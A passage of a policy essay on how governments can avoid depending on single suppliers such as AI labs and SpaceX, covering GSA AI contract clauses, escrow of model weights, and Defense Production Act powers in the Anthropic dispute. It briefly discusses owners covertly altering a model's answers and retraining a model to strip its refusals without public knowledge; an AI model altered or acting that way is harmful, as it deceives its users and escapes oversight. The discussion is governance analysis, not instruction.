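The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to every contract for AI capabilities. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and overridden the vendor's terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* reports that it also required open, standard data formats and software interfaces to prevent "vendor lock-in", so that suppliers would be easier to replace.

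Portability rules of this sort make it cheaper to move an agency's records and connect them to another model, much as Palantir could put a different model into Maven. But they can't ensure that another lab has a good enough model.

The first draft also asked some contractors to vouch for AI providers they did not control. Baker Botts gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every requirement, although it had accepted the provider's standard terms online and could not negotiate them.

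After companies objected, GSA issued a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The government may use the model only for the purposes in the contract, and only with its commercially available features.
- The contractor keeps ownership of the model and does not have to disclose its weights.
- The model's developer, the company that runs it, the company that adapts it and the company that delivers the finished product each have their own obligations.
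- Contractors must make the greatest possible use of American models, whereas the first draft banned foreign ones outright.

The separate obligations could help an agency find out who changed a model, which is hard when several companies stand between the agency and the lab. GSA, which took comments until August, also asked whether the clause deals adequately with foreign owners who might covertly alter a model's answers. An American owner could do the same, for example if it also sold rockets to the agency using the model. Crowell & Moring's account of the revision does not mention the portability rules, so it is unclear whether the revision kept them.

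### Owning the satellites or the weights

A contractor cannot switch off a system that the government owns, but the government still needs someone to replace the system. SpaceX launched 21 satellites for the Space Development Agency's data relay network on 10 October 2026 (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*). The agency runs its satellites itself, but it needed a Falcon 9 to put them in orbit, and that autumn SpaceX turned down two of the agency's future missions.

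Ownership can also mean waiting longer for worse technology. Davenport reports that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the agency had made only "limited progress" in demonstrating laser links between satellites. Starlink was already using them routinely. That gap helps explain why the Space Force was willing to give SpaceX so much of the work.

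For AI, the equivalent is to hold the model's weights. The Pentagon came close to this with Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter or shut down after delivery. A government that uses a lab's own service could instead ask for escrow, in which a trusted third party keeps a copy of the weights and releases it if the lab cuts off service. The government would also need the software that runs the model, enough chips, and people who can operate it.

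Escrow makes more sense for a model than for a rocket. A complete set of Falcon 9 drawings would be of little use without SpaceX's factory and staff, whereas a copied model works as well as the original. The copy would fall behind newer models, but the government would need it only until it had moved to another lab.

A government that holds the weights still needs the lab for new versions. It could run each new version alongside the old one for a month and compare their answers before switching. Every extra copy gives spies another place to steal the weights, so a government should ask for escrow only where losing the model would stop essential work.

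### What the Defense Production Act can order

A government might also compel a company to cooperate. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives the president three main kinds of power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and require companies to accept them. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes the power to gather information, which the Biden administration used to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so the Act no longer has a title that lets the government seize a company's satellites or model weights.

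Agencies routinely use the Act to have their orders filled first. They could use it to put a military satellite on a Falcon 9 that would otherwise carry Starlink satellites, but not to return a grounded Vulcan rocket to flight. The president probably could not use it to force SpaceX to sell Falcon 9 flights after 2028, because the regulations normally let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform.

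The law is even less certain for an AI lab. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two things that Hegseth might have demanded:

If the government demanded Claude without its usage policy, it could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services on "such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the product, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. The regulations also normally let a company turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government.

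**A retrained model that no longer refuses** looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly say that a president can order one. Courts might also see forced retraining as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, one judge refused to order it, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the Act.

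Nobody knows how courts would rule, because presidents have barely used the power to allocate goods and services since the Korean War. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert who says that no one has ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. To use some Title I powers, the president must also find that the product is scarce and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, which would have made those findings harder to justify.

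Even if the government clearly won in court, it might not get a good model. Engineers who thought an order was wrong could do the work badly, and the government would have trouble telling reluctance from ordinary failure. Threatening to issue an order may be more useful than issuing one, since disobeying an order is a crime and most companies would rather negotiate.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for emergency planning because it keeps expiring. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A House bill would extend them to 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to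 GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money from the Act was still going to energy projects in October, including a gas pipeline. This spending doesn't show whether the power to issue new orders was still in force, since work under existing contracts can continue during a lapse.

Title III of the Defense Production Act may be the most useful part of the law for a government that depends on one company, because it can help pay for a competitor. Funding a second launch pad for Blue Origin would fit the Act's purpose at least as well as funding a gas pipeline does.

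### Keeping a company's ability to refuse

Some of these safeguards would also stop a company from refusing to help with an abuse of power. This could matter a great deal with an AI lab, because its models could do work that soldiers or officials might refuse to do. It matters less with a rocket company, whose refusal is rarely needed to keep a government from misusing a GPS satellite.

Keeping logs and naming officials creates little conflict, because a company can still object and an official who gives an unlawful order leaves a record of it. A second supplier makes a refusal less effective but doesn't prevent one, and the lab can still warn the public, as Anthropic did.

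Continuity clauses are harder to get right. A reasonable one would require a lab to continue supporting, for about seven months, the uses it had already accepted, but leave it free to decline new ones. Under such a clause, Anthropic would have continued to help analyse foreign intelligence without having to allow autonomous weapons. But an accepted use can become abusive, for instance if officials turned an intelligence tool on their political opponents, so the clause would need to let a judge release the lab quickly. That is feasible but uncertain, since the two courts that Anthropic asked for quick relief ruled in opposite ways.

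The most far-reaching safeguards are holding the model's weights and using the Defense Production Act. Engineers with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, possibly without the lab or the public finding out. An order under the Act might be more visible, but it would let a president decide what AI may do without a vote in Congress. The law firm Jones Walker points out that forcing a lab to remove its safeguards is itself an extraordinary way to regulate technology.

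Governments should therefore be more willing to use ownership and compulsion for rockets and satellites than for AI models. For models, they can rely more on second suppliers, which cost less than they do for rockets and satellites. If a government needs a copy of a model's weights, the escrow agreement could release them only after the lab has cut off an agreed use, and could forbid retraining without a court's approval. Both Congress and the agency should get the record of any changes, because the senators who asked about the Starshield cap would have learned very little from a log that only the Pentagon could read.
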